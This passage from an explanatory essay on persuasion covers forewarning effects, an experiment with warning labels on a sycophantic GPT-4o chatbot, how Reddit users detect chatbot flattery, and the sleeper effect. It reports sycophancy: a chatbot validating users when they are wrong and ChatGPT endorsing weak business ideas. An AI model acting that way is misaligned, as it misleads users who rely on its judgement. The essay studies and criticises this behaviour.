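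When a topic mattered little to people, warnings also moved them towards the speaker's position before they heard any of the message. Wood and Quinn suggest that people don't like to think of themselves as gullible, and if they already agree, they can't be talked into anything. A resident who hears that a very persuasive consultant is coming to argue for a new bridge might decide that she already liked the idea. Such shifts seem temporary, since in earlier experiments people returned to their original view when the experimenters cancelled the message.

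The resistance isn't necessarily good judgement either. When a topic matters to them, people who expect an attack on their view think of reasons to keep it. A warning that someone intends to persuade them can also make people resist without thinking about the topic, because they dislike having someone try to change their mind. A warning could therefore make councillors who favour repair harder to persuade whether or not the sixty-year figure is right. Inoculation also protects both true and false beliefs. It is less clear what a warning would do for an undecided councillor, who has no position to defend.

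Wood and Quinn included only warnings that came within 15 minutes of the message, so their results don't show whether a warning would still help weeks or months later. Warnings also don't always work when the message is strong. Telling believers in conspiracy theories that an AI system would try to change their minds did not reliably reduce the system's effect on them.

### Labelling a sycophantic chatbot

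A label can warn people throughout a conversation. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner with one of three messages: that the chatbot was AI and not human, that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", or the second message plus a statement that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

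A label saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. They report that recent legislative proposals on social uses of AI focus on this kind of disclosure. The table shows the effects of the other two labels compared with no label, in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
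| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Only the results in the first four rows are statistically significant. People trusted the labelled chatbot a little less, but how they saw their own conflict did not reliably change.

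The contrast is less sharp than the article's title suggests. The labels lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief in their own rightness by a similar amount, 0.08 or 0.09. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a label's influence as negligible only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For the two explicit labels, the data meet that standard in only one of four cases, the effect of the longer warning on willingness to repair the relationship, and the other three results are inconclusive. Everyone talked to the same sycophantic system, so the experiment doesn't show how much influence there was for a label to remove. It does show that the labels had no large effect, and that a drop in trust is poor evidence that a warning has protected anyone.

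People's feeling that the chatbot understood them hardly changed, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the labels may have changed only their considered opinion of it. Similarly, in the department store experiments, people who discounted the store's flattery still had a warmer gut reaction to the store. The researchers suggest that people may also have thought the warning applied to other users, or felt that knowing about the problem was enough to protect them. They propose changing the systems as well, for example by having them present several perspectives or ask questions before taking the user's side. A chatbot that asked the councillor where her figure came from would help her more than a warning banner would.

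### How users catch it themselves

Some users find ways to test a chatbot without any label. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They read part of this material closely to learn how people recognised sycophancy and responded to it.

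Many users watched for stock praise, such as replies that began with "Perfect" or called an ordinary question phenomenal. This catches flattery but misses a system that agrees with everything in a neutral tone. Others tested the system against what they already knew. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup fed it weak business ideas on purpose, and it supported them all. Some pretended to be someone else to hide whose work the system was judging. Users also compared its answers with those of other chatbots, search engines and books, or noticed that it reversed its answer when they rephrased the question.

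Giving a system bad ideas is a good way to test it because the user knows what the answer should be. The test gives her some of the feedback that helped students stop following an AI system that had misled them. The councillor could open two new conversations, saying in one that she prefers the new bridge and in the other that she prefers the repair, and ask each time whether she is right. If the system agrees with her both times, she should ignore its agreement. If it recommends the new bridge both times, it has passed a test for sycophancy, but it may still be repeating the brochure's sixty-year figure. Asking a second chatbot won't help much if both got the figure from the same website.

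Memory is a less reliable guide, because people can easily mix up versions when they compare them from memory. One user recalled that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that later versions became too agreeable. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account that it withdrew the update it finished releasing that April because it was so flattering, though the user may have meant a different version.

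Noshin and colleagues studied people who had noticed sycophancy and wanted to discuss it. Users who never noticed it had nothing to post, so the study can't show how often people catch it or how often they mistake agreement with a good idea for sycophancy. Those who noticed it often tried to correct it, for example by telling the chatbot to take on a more critical persona. Others wanted the affirmation. Some people who were isolated or dealing with trauma sought it out for emotional support, and the researchers argue that removing it entirely may be a mistake. A system could still comfort a user after a hard day without agreeing with them when they ask for a judgement about a bridge.

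### Does distrust last until the vote?

Suppose the councillor learns after the speech that the builder is paying the consultant. She discounts what he said, but the vote is three weeks away, and a sleeper effect could make his claim about the sixty years more convincing by then. Kumkale and Albarracín, in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets to find out when the effect occurs.

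On average, the effect was barely visible. People who had a reason to distrust a message moved 0.08 standard deviations towards it between the first test and a later one, typically a little over two weeks afterwards. But people who had never received the message moved by the same amount, so forgetting may not have caused the change. Over the same period, people who had received the message from a trusted source moved about 0.21 standard deviations away from it, so the gap between trusted and distrusted speakers narrowed mainly because agreement with the trusted ones fell.

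The effect was larger, at about 0.25 standard deviations, when people learned the reason for distrust after the message and had been able and motivated to think about what it said. When the reason came first, Kumkale and Albarracín found no reliable increase. This fits Chaiken's failure to find a sleeper effect, because her students read the unlikeable administrator's insults before his arguments. One explanation is that people who follow an argument closely remember it longer than a doubt raised at the end.

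The careful councillor may therefore be more at risk than the bored one. She listened closely to the figures and learned only afterwards about the builder's payments to the consultant. It would have been better to ask, before he began, who was paying him.

Discounting was also incomplete on the first test. People with a reason to distrust the message still agreed with it more than people who had never received it, by 0.19 standard deviations. That can be reasonable, since a biased speaker can still give good arguments. But it would be a mistake for the council, because its only evidence for the sixty years is the word of the man it has stopped trusting and a brochure it has never seen.

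Reminding people why they distrusted a claim may help. In 11 of the data sets, the sleeper effect tended to be smaller where more people remembered the reason for distrust. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations when the researchers reminded people of the distrusted source just before the later test, and rose by 0.11 when they didn't. Either change could have been chance, but both are consistent with the other results. The councillor could write "builder's figure, not checked" next to "sixty years" in her notes and reread it before she votes.
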